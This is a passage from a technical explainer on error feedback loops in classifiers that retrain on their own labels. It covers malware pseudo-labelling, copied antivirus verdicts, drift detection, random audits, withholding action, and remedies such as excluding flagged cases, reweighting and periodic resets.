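In ADAPT, each month's model labels the files that train the next month's model, so an error can pass from one version to the next. LFreeDA, the Windows system by Li and Bertino, avoids this by training a new labelling model every month on the same original labelled files and that month's unlabelled ones, without using the previous month's pseudo-labels.

LFreeDA turns the bytes of each program into grey pixels, and its labelling model works on the resulting images. The model learns to describe files in a way that doesn't reveal whether they are old or new, so that what it has learned from the old labels also applies to the new files. LFreeDA then keeps a pseudo-label only if the model is at least 95% confident and the file resembles others with the same label. The second check helps because a model can be confident and wrong. The system then trains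 a separate detector on the remaining files, using a map of the possible paths through each program's code.

On the 2024 malware, the two checks raised the share of correct pseudo-labels from 79.8% to 88.2%, and LFreeDA kept 61% of the files. About one in eight of the kept labels was still wrong. The final detector had an average accuracy of 82% and an F1 score of 79% over five monthly updates, tested from August to December. It was 7.6 to 12.6 points more accurate than detectors without updates and 2.8 to 4 points less accurate than detectors updated with true labels.

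We can learn little about false positives from these figures, because Li and Bertino measured accuracy and F1, which don't separate false alarms from missed malware. They also took their harmless files from clean Windows installations with common applications and assumed that harmless software stays much the same over time. Only the malware in their test changed from month to month, so the test couldn't show whether false positives rise when harmless software changes.

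LFreeDA's protection against accumulating errors also depends on the original labels staying useful. The last test came seven months after the last labelled malware. As the gap grows, the labelling model will presumably become worse at connecting old files with new ones, and somebody will have to label a fresh set. Even with recent labels, the method performed poorly when there were few examples. In a test with seven malware families, some with fewer than 60 new files to learn from, its accuracy was only 52.9%, lower than that of an earlier method that had ten true labels per class.

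### Scanners that copy one another

Security companies can also get labels from their competitors. VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many companies' products, shows which ones flag a file as malicious. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* used it to label about 1.1 million Microsoft Office documents containing macros (small programs inside a document). A document counted as malicious if at least five companies' products flagged it, and as harmless if none did and it had been on the site for at least a month.

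This is a cautious rule, and the paper cites a year-long study in which most such labels were stable. But it works best if the companies reach their verdicts independently. Suppose each of five scanners wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. If their errors are unrelated, all five will flag one harmless file in ten billion. If the other four always copy the first, all five will flag one in a hundred. Even if the four copy only one in ten of its verdicts, and copy the same ones, all five will flag about one in a thousand. A developer who sees five matching verdicts can't tell these situations apart.

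Around 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky tested for such copying by deliberately flagging harmless files as malware, and other companies' products began to flag them too. In 2015, Reuters reported allegations that Kaspersky had sabotaged competitors by tricking them into flagging harmless files. Kaspersky denied it. Whether or not any sabotage took place, copying is a risk because an honest mistake by one company can spread in the same way.

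Companies that copy each other's verdicts can create an error feedback loop even if none of them trains on its own. If company A wrongly flags a file, company B may copy the verdict and train on it. When A later looks for confirmation, it finds that B agrees. DroidEvolver has a similar weakness. It retrains any of its five models that disagree with the verdict until they match it, so their agreement is no longer evidence about the app.

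The same problem affects the experiments in this field. MORPH's Android apps come from a collection that identifies malware by running several antivirus products, so the tests can't reveal mistakes that those products share.

### Patching a detector with reported false positives

The 2020 paper on macros started from a problem with a deployed detector, which kept flagging 58 harmless documents, most of them from two widely used financial programs. Their macros were large and complicated and behaved much like malicious ones. Customers couldn't work without these documents, and exempting them individually didn't help because an exemption stopped working whenever somebody edited the file.

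To correct such errors immediately, the paper adjusts a linear model. The features x of the file come from a neural network, the model has weights w, and the score is w·x, with positive scores meaning malware. The label y is +1 for malware and −1 for a harmless file. The new weights are

w + τyx, with τ = (1 − y(w·x)) / ‖x‖².

This is the smallest change to the weights that moves the file's score exactly to y. Suppose a harmless file has a score of +0.4. If a user reports the error, y is −1 and the score falls by 1.4 to −1. If the system instead trained on its own verdict with the same formula, y would be +1 and the score would rise by 0.6 to +1. Either update also moves the scores of similar files, so one report can correct many false positives, but a wrong pseudo-label can create several.

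The researchers presented the 58 documents to the model one at a time, in 200 random orders, and corrected each error as it occurred. Without corrections, the model would have flagged 58.6% of them. With corrections, it flagged 4.3%, or about two or three documents, and never more than five. With a standard training step, which makes smaller changes, the model needed at least 13 corrections.

The patch also cut the share of malicious documents the model found in a large test set from 58% to 28%, and its false positive rate from about 0.1% to 0.001%. Resetting the threshold to allow a 0.1% false positive rate brought detection back to 58%, and the model still flagged none of the 58 documents. But the company's normal detector found 99.65% of the malware, so the paper recommends switching to the patched model only for customers who have reported such an error. It argues that customers who get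 too many false alarms may turn the protection off.

Users can be wrong too, and a user who reports real malware as harmless would teach the model to let it through. The paper therefore adds a check that runs on the customer's computer. The method divides the training data into 1,024 groups of similar files and stores a summary of each group, including its share of malware. Before accepting a correction, the system uses these summaries to estimate how much the change would harm the detector overall.

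The researchers tested the check by swapping labels, and its estimates closely followed the actual damage. The check always compares the patched model with the original, because a series of small changes could otherwise add up without any single one looking dangerous. A wrong correction that affected only a few unusual files would probably still pass.

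## How can the loop be detected before it does harm?

Developers usually monitor a classifier after launch to catch concept drift, a change in the world that makes an older classifier wrong. Most of their tools watch its error rate, its inputs or its own confidence. An error feedback loop can leave the inputs unchanged while the other two signals improve. In the seven-band example, where every false positive becomes a recorded positive, the signals develop like this:

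| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate against the recorded labels | 16% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate implied by the classifier's confidence | 27% | 19% | 16% | 13% |
| Share of cases flagged | 29% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Share that the round 1 version would flag | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| True error rate | 25% | 26% | 31% | 31% |
| True false positive rate | 13% | 26% | 41% | 41% |

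Developers who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the classifier was getting better.

### Detectors that watch the error rate

Detectors of this kind form the largest group of drift detectors, according to the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020). One of the most cited is the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced in 2004. The classifier decides a case and then receives the label. If it has been wrong on a share e of the first i cases, the statistical uncertainty of that share is

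u = √(e(1 − e)/i).

DDM stores the values of e and u from the moment when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when the current e + u reaches the stored e plus twice the stored u, and declares drift when it reaches the stored e plus three times the stored u. It then trains a new classifier on only the cases that arrived since the warning.

DDM works well when the labels are true. In one of Gama and colleagues' tests, the rule that determined the labels reversed after 1,000 cases. A neural network finished with an error rate of 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it.

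In the seven-band example, the recorded error rate after the first 700 cases is 16%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. DDM would give a warning at about 19% and declare drift at about 20%, but the recorded error rate falls, so it does neither. With true labels, and ignoring chance fluctuations, DDM would give a warning in round 3 and declare drift in round 5. Even then, detection is late because DDM counts all errors together. The loop adds false positives but also removes missed positives, so the total rises by only a quarter while the false positive rate triples.

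*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, another widely used detector. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and compares the older part with the newer part. When their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part, so the window grows while the average is stable and shrinks after it changes.

ADWIN can also react to a fall in the error rate, so it might raise an alarm during the loop. But developers would probably take a falling error rate as an improvement. An automatic response could make the loop worse, because both detectors discard old data after an alarm, and the oldest labels are the reliable ones that slow the loop down.

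### Detectors that watch the inputs

A detector can also find some feedback loops without using labels, by checking whether the cases themselves have changed, such as whether patients are older or emails longer than before. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) simulated loops in which a prediction makes similar cases more common. For example, if a bank approves a certain kind of loan, more people may apply for it.

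The drift detector ADWIN, applied to the cases' features, reliably detected all but the weakest of these loops when paired with a simple threshold classifier. DDM, a drift detector that monitors the error rate, failed in every setting because the loops didn't raise that rate and sometimes lowered it.

In the loop Adam and colleagues define, the features stay the same and only the recorded label changes. A patient whom the model wrongly marks as dying has the same heart rate and blood values as before, so ADWIN would detect no change in the inputs. An exception is a classifier whose features include traces of its own earlier decisions, such as the number of previous alerts about a patient.

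The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) explains that if the inputs keep the same distribution while their relation to the label changes, developers can't detect the change without collecting labels. Pseudo-labels can't replace collected labels because, as *CADM* (2023) points out, comparing two batches of data by labels from the same classifier can't reveal a change in the true labels. In a loop, even newly collected labels help only if they come from records that the classifier hasn't influenced.

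Input detectors also flag harmless changes. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that detecting a shift doesn't show how it affects the model. They propose reproducing the shift in older data with known labels and testing the model on the result. To do this, developers must work out whether the population has changed or a fault in the data pipeline has distorted the features. The method seems useful for ordinary drift, but if a loop leaves the inputs unchanged, developers have no shift to reproduce.

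### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a classifier is well calibrated, 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are positive. Developers can then estimate its accuracy from its scores alone, by averaging the chance that each decision is correct. That chance is 80% for a flagged case with a score of 0.8, and 70% for an unflagged case with a score of 0.3.

The loop destroys the calibration this estimate depends on. By round 4 of the seven-band example, the classifier gives the top three bands a probability of 100%, but only 62% of the cases in them are positive. Its scores imply an accuracy of 87%, up from 73% in round 1, while its true accuracy has fallen from 75% to 69%. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) similarly warns that uncertainty-based detectors rely on signals from the model itself and may not fully capture a change in the process that generates the data.

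Users may also trust a confident model more. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) finds that a house-pricing algorithm's stated confidence and people's reliance on it reinforce each other. People pay prices closer to the estimate, the next model trains on those prices, and its estimates appear more accurate. The result comes mainly from a mathematical model, because the available data could confirm only its basic assumptions.

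Recent methods try to separate harmful changes from harmless ones without new labels. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, do this by measuring disagreement. Their method, called D3M, has three steps:

1. The developers train a classifier whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions.
2. On held-out cases like the training data, they measure how far the most deviant version disagrees with the main prediction. They repeat this many times to learn what is normal.
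3. After launch, they measure the same disagreement on batches of new, unlabelled cases, and raise an alarm if it is unusually high.

D3M relies on plausible versions of a classifier agreeing on familiar cases and disagreeing on cases their training didn't prepare them for. With batches of 50 cases, it detected a harmful change in 69% of tests on heart-disease data and 99% of tests on images of lymph nodes. With batches of 10, the rates were 38% and 89%. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a shortcoming. D3M raised few false alarms on hospital records from after 2018, where the model's performance had hardly declined.

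D3M addresses a problem that begins with a change in the inputs, and its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change. If the inputs stay the same, D3M should raise alarms only at its normal false alarm rate, however many labels have been corrupted. Retraining probably makes the loop harder to detect with D3M. Similar false positives all return to the training data with the same wrong label, so the different versions of the next classifier are likely to agree about them.

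Another approach is to train a separate program to predict where the classifier is wrong. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes such a method by Amoukou and colleagues, which uses the predicted errors to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. This could help if the program were trained on correct labels, but a program trained on a loop's records with p = 1 would learn that the classifier's flags are never wrong.

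### Comparing the classifier with an earlier one

Developers can count flags without knowing any labels. In the seven-band example, the share of cases flagged rises from 29% to 43% to 57%, which is far too large a rise to be chance with 700 cases per round. But a real increase in positive cases would look the same. A flu epidemic and a feedback loop can both double the number of patients a hospital's model flags.

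Tracking the flagged share also won't reveal some loops. With p = 0.25, the classifier in the example flags 29% in every round while its 60 false positives keep returning. The share also can't rise if developers reset the threshold to keep it constant, perhaps because a team can investigate only 100 cases a week.

To help separate a loop from a real increase, developers keep a copy of the classifier from before launch, never retrain it, and run it on the new cases without acting on its output. In an epidemic, both versions should flag more patients. In the seven-band example, the old version still flags 29% in round 4 because the cases haven't changed, while the current one flags 57%.

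Growing disagreement between the current version and the frozen one doesn't prove that the current one is wrong, since it may have learned something new and true. The frozen version also gets worse with age. The Android malware detector from 2012, for instance, missed much of the later malware, so a good update would often have disagreed with it.

The cases where the two versions disagree are still a good place to look for errors. In round 4, they disagree about 200 cases, and 123 of the current version's extra flags are wrong. People who independently label a sample of these cases would soon find many of those errors. But the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, such as the 60 false positives from round 1, which both still flag.

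Developers can also keep a test set that they labelled before launch. The loop can't change those labels, so the test set gives the true figures in the table for as long as its cases remain typical. The false positive rate is the most useful figure to watch because it doubles between rounds 1 and 2, while the true error rate rises by only about one point, which would be easy to dismiss.

A fixed test set becomes outdated. One for malware, for example, contains none of the new families that appear every month and no harmless software released since it was built, so it can't be used to measure how often the classifier wrongly flags newer harmless software. Adding recent cases keeps the test set relevant, but their labels must come from an independent source.

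### Auditing a random sample

An independent audit supplies such labels. The organisation draws a random sample of cases and has people or tests label them without access to the classifier's output. Random sampling and withholding the output are meant to keep the audit from repeating the errors it is looking for.

The auditors shouldn't see the classifier's scores. They also shouldn't receive only flagged cases, because they would then know how the classifier had labeled each one. Mixing in unflagged cases prevents this and also reveals some of the positives the classifier missed.

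The sample has to be random within each group. Many organisations already label some cases by hand, but they often choose the ones the classifier is least certain about, as ADAPT did with its 50 true labels a month. Those labels are good for training, but they don't show how often the classifier is wrong overall, because they leave out its confident mistakes.

Detecting a smaller change requires a larger audit. In the seven-band example, the share of wrong flags rises from 30% in round 1 to 38.3% in round 2. To detect this rise, auditors need to label about 195 flagged cases, assuming the usual statistical standards of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. They would raise the alarm if at least 70 of those flags were wrong. They would expect 58 or 59 wrong flags without the rise and about 75 with it.

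| Rise in the share of wrong flags | Flagged cases to label |
|---|---|
| 30% to 35% | about 535 |
| 30% to 38.3% (round 2) | about 195 |
| 30% to 45.8% (round 3) | about 56 |
| 1% to 2% | about 790 |

By round 3 the audit would need less than a third as many cases, but the classifier would have retrained on two rounds of wrong labels. The best time to audit is before each update, while developers can still keep the new labels out of the training data.

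These numbers apply only if the developers know the starting share exactly. If they have to estimate it from an earlier audit, they need about 400 cases in each audit to detect the same rise from 30% to 38.3%. A careful audit at launch therefore makes a later rise easier to detect.

Auditors can find no errors even when a classifier makes some. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. An audit of 100 cases with no errors is therefore consistent with an error rate of 3%. To confirm the false positive rate of 0.05% that Bursztein gives for Gmail, auditors would need to check 6,000 legitimate messages and find none in the spam folder. A filter with a rate of exactly 0.05% would pass that test only about one time in 20.

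When the sought class is rare, auditors must check even more unflagged cases to find one that the classifier missed. In the database of 1,000,000 people, the 989,110 people the classifier didn't flag included 100 it should have flagged. Auditors would have to examine nearly 30,000 unflagged people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A sample of ten flagged people, by contrast, would contain about nine false positives. Auditors looking for false positives should therefore concentrate on flagged cases.

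The same audit can measure the propagation probability, p, if the auditors look up how the organisation recorded each false positive they found. If 59 of 195 flags are wrong and the records list 50 of those 59 as confirmed, p is about 0.85, which means reviewers filtered out about 15% of the false positives. In the seven-band example, a p of 0.5 was enough for the error to spread, so 0.85 would be a reason to stop retraining on these labels.

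### Making a small audit go further

True labels are expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few of them with many labels from a model. They first estimate the classifier's error rate from the model's labels, then use the true labels to measure how far off that estimate is:

estimated error rate = error rate by model labels on the unlabelled cases + (true error rate − error rate by model labels) on the audited cases.

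Suppose a second model labels 20% of a large number of flags as wrong. On 100 audited flags, it labels 18% as wrong, but the auditors find that 30% are wrong. The second model therefore underestimates the error rate by about 12 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 32%. On average, this correction removes the bias however poor the second model is. A better model makes the estimate less variable, so detecting a rise in the error rate takes fewer audited flags.

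The monitor raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of the error rate exceeds the rate at launch by more than a chosen tolerance. Developers can check it after every batch and still keep the overall chance of a false alarm within the limit they set. Zhang and colleagues proved this guarantee without assumptions about how the data change. They contrast the monitor with methods that use no true labels, which need assumptions about the classifier's calibration that are hard to verify.

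In the main experiment, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step, while the images gradually became noisier. The average error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for true labels alone. A method without true labels didn't raise an alarm during the experiment. In a test with a language model that answered questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method needed about 500 steps to raise the alarm, and true labels alone needed about 530.

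Using the model labels reduced the number of true labels needed by only about 5%. Both methods were also slow to detect a rise in errors, partly because they track the average error rate since launch, which good early results keep low.

The classifier can even supply the model labels itself. Counting its errors would then be useless, because its predictions would always match its own labels. The researchers therefore measured how far its confidence was from the label, and the alarm still came about 30 steps earlier than with true labels alone.

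But the audited labels must be true and come from a random sample. If developers take the labels from the records of a loop with p = 1, every flag appears correct in both parts of the formula, so the estimated share of wrong flags is 0% plus a correction of 0%.

### Withholding action at random

An audit fails if the classifier's decision has already changed the outcome. Developers can instead take no action on a few randomly chosen flags and see what happens. Gower-Winter and colleagues use a similar experiment, the CheckerBoard test, to find out whether predictions are changing the data. The test divides cases into groups by the value of one feature. It gives every case in a group the same prediction, whatever the classifier would have predicted, and regularly swaps the groups' predictions. If the mix of incoming cases changes along with the assigned predictions, the predictions are probably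 the cause.

The test detected nearly all the simulated loops except the weakest in data on drinking water and loans. It detected none in data on credit-card fraud, where only 0.172% of the cases were positive. When there was no loop, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. It also requires making deliberate mistakes, which Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge may be unethical or impractical.

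A loop that changes only the labels needs a less drastic experiment, because the developers can limit it to flagged cases. Let s be the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. If nobody acts on a flag, the records should show a positive share of s. If people act on it, the recorded share, A, is s + p(1 − s). The difference gives the propagation probability:

p = (A − s)/(1 − s).

Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 cases, and the organisation withholds action in a random 200. Of the other 9,800, 90% are recorded as positive, compared with only 62% of the 200. Then p is 0.28/0.38, or about 0.74. With 200 withheld cases, p probably lies between 0.68 and 0.78. If the flags had no influence on the records, both groups would have about the same share of positives.

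The organisation need not withhold action equally often everywhere. It might choose 10% of the flags with scores just above the threshold and only 1% of the rest, where a mistake is less likely and inaction more dangerous. Each withheld case must then count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

| | Flags | Withheld | Wrong among the withheld | Weight | Estimated wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
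| Just above the threshold | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Higher scores | 4,000 | 40 | 4 | 100 | 400 |

The estimate is 1,000 wrong flags out of 5,000, or 20%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 46% (64 wrong flags among the 140 withheld), because the sample contains so many doubtful cases.

Withholding flags as an experiment works only if the true outcome becomes known without anyone acting on the case. A borrower repays or defaults whether or not the bank has marked the loan as risky. But tax fraud may never come to light if nobody investigates, so a fraudster whose flag the tax office withholds would look innocent, and the classifier would seem worse than it is. Where outcomes can stay hidden, the organisation has to independently examine the cases whose flags it withheld, as in an audit.

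Withholding action also harms people if the flags are right. In the example with 200 withheld flags, 124 were correct, and a hospital couldn't ignore 124 correct warnings of sepsis to measure p. The ethics depend on what the flag leads to, though. When a model recommends ending intensive treatment, withholding the recommendation means the treatment continues. That can burden a dying patient, but it avoids the worst mistake, which is ending treatment for someone who could have recovered.

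### Finding the individual wrong labels

Audits and experiments estimate how many labels are wrong. It would be more convenient to have a program find the wrong ones, and the three methods that Adam and colleagues tested in 2022 try to do so:

- The simplest selects the recorded positives about which the classifier is least confident.
- Leave-one-out validation trains the classifier with and without a case, and suspects the label if leaving the case out improves performance on separate, correctly labelled data.
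- Data Shapley extends this by asking how much a case helps or hurts on average when different subsets of the other cases are in the training data. The researchers used a faster approximation of it.

For each method, they measured the share of wrong labels it found as it discarded more of the recorded positives. Random selection is the baseline, because discarding 20% of the positives at random removes about 20% of the wrong labels. They compared labels flipped at random from negative to positive with labels flipped by the loop.

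The loop's errors were harder to find than random ones on both datasets. On the income data, selecting by low confidence worked best. This makes sense because false positives are likely just above the threshold, where their low confidence makes them easy to suspect. On the credit-risk data, no method found the loop's errors better than chance, and only the low-confidence method beat chance at finding random errors.

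The credit-risk task was harder, and the classifier's AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.90 on the income data. It probably gave many negatives high scores too, which would make low confidence a poor clue to its errors. Weak classifiers make the most false positives, so these methods may fail where developers need them most. The experiment was small, however, because the methods were slow. It was limited to 200 new cases per dataset, and the researchers left out the intensive-care data, for which the calculations would have taken too long.

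Calculating how many labels are wrong is easier than identifying which ones. With p = 1, a false positive rate of γ and N recorded negatives, the expected number of false recorded positives is γN/(1 − γ). If the rate is 20% and the records contain 80 negatives, there were originally 100, and the classifier turned 20 into positives. Adam and colleagues used this formula to decide how many suspicious cases to discard. But the formula requires the current false positive rate, which the loop raises, so a rate measured before launch will soon produce an underestimate.

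### When nobody can learn the true answer

Auditors can check a classifier's labels if they can find out the true ones. A message's intended recipient, for example, can usually say whether it is spam. For other decisions, the true label is what would have happened without the decision. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of lending, where later data may include only the loans that the bank approved. Auditors can check whether a rejected applicant's income was recorded correctly, but they can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid.

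If the decision is reversible and the stakes are moderate, random withholding can fill this gap. A bank can lend to a few applicants chosen at random from those its model rejects. It then learns how often such rejections are wrong, but not whether any particular applicant who was denied a loan would have repaid it.

For patients whom a model marks as dying, hospitals can fall back on clinicians' before-and-after judgements, as Adam and colleagues suggest. Asking clinicians only afterwards is enough when a decision is easy to judge in hindsight, such as whether a diagnostic test that a model recommended was necessary. Adam and colleagues consider it practical to ask about every prediction in such cases.

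Suppose clinicians assess 200 patients whom the model has flagged as terminally ill. They judge 120 of them terminally ill before seeing the prediction and 170 afterwards, so they have changed their minds in 50 of the 80 cases where they first disagreed with the model. This share measures how strongly the prediction influences them, and a high share suggests that their confirmations add little independent evidence.

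It doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. Some of the 50 changes may be improvements, if the model detected a danger that the clinicians missed. The clinicians' first opinions may also be wrong.

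## How can the loop be stopped or repaired?

Developers can stop an error feedback loop without knowing which individual labels are wrong. The errors grow only while every step of the cycle keeps running, so it is enough to interrupt one step. The most drastic way is to stop retraining, but the classifier then becomes outdated, as the Android malware detectors did. Other remedies act at a particular step and have different costs:

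| Step in the cycle | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags a negative case | A higher threshold or a simpler model | More missed positives |
| The false positive enters the records as a positive | Labels from people or tests that don't depend on the classifier | Time and expert staff |
| Retraining learns the wrong label | Leaving out, down-weighting or correcting suspect records | Some correct labels lose their influence too |
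| The next version builds on the faulty one | A reset to an earlier version | The loss of useful learning |

A higher threshold and independent labels reduce the number of wrong labels but rarely eliminate them, so developers also need a way to limit the damage from the rest.

### Leaving out the cases the classifier flagged

In their 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues compared four ways of retraining on suspect records. They used the intensive-care data, a network with four hidden layers, an initial false positive rate of 20% and a propagation probability p of 1. Judged by the AUC, the remedies ranked as follows, from most to least effective:

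1. leaving out every new case that the classifier had flagged
2. reweighting the cases with the help of a correctly labelled validation set
3. correcting for the known false positive rate
4. leaving out the recorded positives about which the classifier was least confident

The ranking was similar on the income data, although the correction helped less there. The AUC isn't a complete test, since it can stay stable while the false positive rate climbs. But Adam and colleagues (2020) also looked at precision, recall and missed deaths, and leaving out the flagged cases was still among the best methods.

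Adding only unflagged new cases to the training data works because, in the simulation, only flagged cases can get a wrong label. In the seven-band example, suppose the developers keep the 700 correctly labelled cases they started with and add only unflagged new ones. The classifier then flags the top two bands in every round, and its false positive rate stays at 13%.

They do have to keep the original cases. If they retrained only on new, unflagged cases, they would have no examples from the top two bands. The estimate for band 6 would come from band 5 alone and fall to 0.45, so the classifier would stop flagging band 6, even though 60% of its cases are positive.

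Even with the original data, the classifier learns little about new positives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new patients die, and the classifier flags 70 of them along with 180 survivors. Excluding all 250 flagged patients leaves 30 deaths among 750, or 4% instead of 10%. The classifier failed to predict those 30 deaths, so they aren't typical.

Discarding the labels of flagged cases improved the AUC on the hospital data even when there was no loop, where one would expect it to do harm. Adam and colleagues call the method's success "highly data-dependent" for this reason. The loss is probably larger where flags are usually right, because if 95% of them are correct, developers discard 19 good labels for every bad one.

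The 2022 comparison also couldn't show what harm comes from leaving out all flagged cases when reviewers catch most false alarms, because with p = 1 there were no corrected false alarms to lose. When reviewers do catch them, these cases return to the data as correctly labelled negatives, which are the examples that hard negative mining uses to improve a detector. Without them, the classifier keeps making the same mistakes.

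### Reweighting, correcting and selective dropping

The reweighting method by Ren and colleagues estimates, at each training step, how learning from a case would affect the model's errors on a separate set of correctly labelled cases. It weights each case in proportion to how much it would reduce those errors, and gives zero weight to cases that would increase them. If three cases would change the errors by −0.03, −0.01 and +0.02, their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

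This remedy required the most computation of the four, and somebody has to supply the correct labels, for example through an independent audit. When there was no feedback loop, it did worse than ordinary retraining because it slowed learning from new data. That is a serious drawback if the developers are retraining because the world has changed.

The correction for the false positive rate is much cheaper. Adam and colleagues took it from economics, where Hausman and colleagues (1998) had studied wrongly recorded answers, such as dishonest replies to survey questions. Let f(x) be the model's estimate that a case is truly positive, and α the chance that a negative case gets recorded as positive. The chance that the record says "positive" is then

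g(x) = f(x) + α(1 − f(x)).

During training, the developers compare g, rather than f, with the recorded labels. Suppose half of the cases in a group are positive and α is 0.2. Then 60% of the cases will be recorded as positive, because a fifth of the negatives have the wrong label. An ordinary model would learn a score of 0.6. With the correction, the model learns an f of 0.5, the true share, because that makes g equal to 0.6.

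The correction also reduces the influence of each recorded positive on the model. With α = 0.2, the push towards a higher score is about 71% weaker for a recorded positive that currently scores 0.1, and a third weaker for one that scores 0.5. Recorded negatives keep their full influence, so a few wrong positives among many correct negatives do less damage.

But the formula assumes that every negative case has the same chance of a wrong label, which is false in a loop. In a flagged group with p = 1, every record is positive, so g and f must both be 1, whatever the true share is. The correction can still slow the spread to neighbouring groups. In the seven-band example with α = 0.13, the error spreads by one band instead of two. Band 5 still rises above the threshold, to 0.53, but band 4 reaches only 0.43 instead of 0.51.

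Adam and colleagues recommend the correction wherever error amplification is a risk, because it is easy to add and developers can combine it with other remedies. They don't report what harm it does when there is no loop. Judging by the formula, it would make the scores too low. With α = 0.2 and correct labels, a group with 55% positives would get a score of 0.44, and a threshold of 0.5 would miss all the positives in that group.

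Dropping only low-confidence positives is meant to keep more of the good data, but it leaves in the classifier's confident mistakes. It also removes correctly labelled borderline cases, whether or not there is a feedback loop.

In the 2020 study, the low-confidence method did worse than removing recorded deaths at random. The random method estimates how many deaths are false from the rise in recorded mortality. If the rate rises from 10% to 28% among 1,000 patients, it removes 180 of the 280 recorded deaths. The formula printed for the low-confidence method multiplies the same rise of 18 percentage points by only the number of flagged patients. With 250 flagged patients, it would remove 45 deaths. If that isn't a misprint, the method may have failed partly because it removed too few cases. Both calculations also count a real rise in mortality as error, so they could delete correct records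 during an epidemic.

### Returning to an earlier version

Another option is to let the model learn for a while and then discard what it has learned. Researchers have tested such resets mainly in test-time adaptation, where an image classifier adjusts itself to a stream of unlabelled images, for example from a camera in changing weather. A common method changes the model after each batch to make it more confident in its answers, which reinforces the error when an answer is wrong.

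In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested such classifiers on runs of 7.5 million images. Each image had two kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, and one gradually gave way to the other. Nearly all existing adaptation methods eventually made the model less accurate than it would have been without adaptation. The researchers then tried resetting the model to its starting weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images.

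| Method | Accuracy on the medium-difficulty runs | Average over five tests |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| Tent, which only increases confidence | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| EATA, which also penalises moving away from the starting weights | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| Regular resets | 38.9% | 37.9% |

On the medium runs, resets did better than EATA with seven of nine model designs, by 4.5 points on average, and slightly worse with the other two. On the hardest runs, EATA did better with four of the nine.

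Resets do little harm here because the model learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. It reached its best accuracy after only about 200 batches. In a separate test, resetting every 125 batches gave an accuracy of 42.1%, because the model lost its progress too often. Accuracy was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 batches and 46.4% with resets every 2,000. Press and colleagues also found that the model's weights grew very large only after its accuracy had collapsed, so monitoring them would have given no useful warning.

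Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, studied conditions that return, like day and night in front of a surveillance camera. They showed classifiers the same sequence of distorted images 20 times. The model without adaptation had an error rate of 43.5%. One adaptation method, RoTTA, had an error rate of 24.6% the first time and 70.3% the last time, so a test that ran through the sequence only once would have made it look successful.

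Hoang and colleagues say a model has collapsed when it no longer predicts a class that still occurs, and they consider a reset the only remedy. To explain how a model collapses, they analysed a simple two-class classifier that represents each class by the average of the cases it has assigned to that class. Their analysis concerns missed positives, but it also applies to false positives if the classes are swapped.

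Let D be the distance between the true averages of the positives and the negatives. Let d be the distance from the classifier's estimated positive average to the true negative average, and ε the share of flagged cases that are really negative. The estimated average moves towards the negatives as long as

ε > 1 − d/D.

If the classifier starts with the right average, any false positives start the drift. If the error rate ε stays at 10%, the drift stops once the average has moved a tenth of the way. But the shift can cause more false positives, which raises ε and lets the average move further. In a simulation that flipped 10% of the correct positive pseudo-labels in each batch, the two classes eventually merged into one.

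PeTTA, a gentler alternative to resets, measures how far the model's internal representation of each class has moved from the original. As that distance grows, PeTTA makes smaller updates and pulls the model back more strongly. It also penalises predictions that differ from the original model's. In the same 20-round test, PeTTA had an average error rate of 22.8%, compared with 31.9% for regular resets. On a harder dataset with 1,000 classes, the rates were 60.5% for PeTTA and 72.8% for resets.

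Resets kept the error rate stable in both tests, but the model had to relearn the same conditions repeatedly. The comparison with PeTTA may be unfair to resets, because Hoang and colleagues describe resetting after every 1,000 images, while Press and colleagues reset after every 1,000 batches, which is 64 times less often. PeTTA also needs statistics from the original training data, and Hoang and colleagues don't claim that it eliminates the accumulation of errors.

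More recent work tries to choose when to reset the model. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets it when its confidence or the pattern of its predictions changes suspiciously, and reports accuracy 2 to 3 percentage points higher than with fixed intervals. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) resets only part of the network when it seems close to collapse. This method averaged 38.3% accuracy, compared with 35.9% for the best fixed interval and 7.7% for the shortest. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticizes resets because accuracy drops sharply after each one, which matters if people are relying on the system at that moment.

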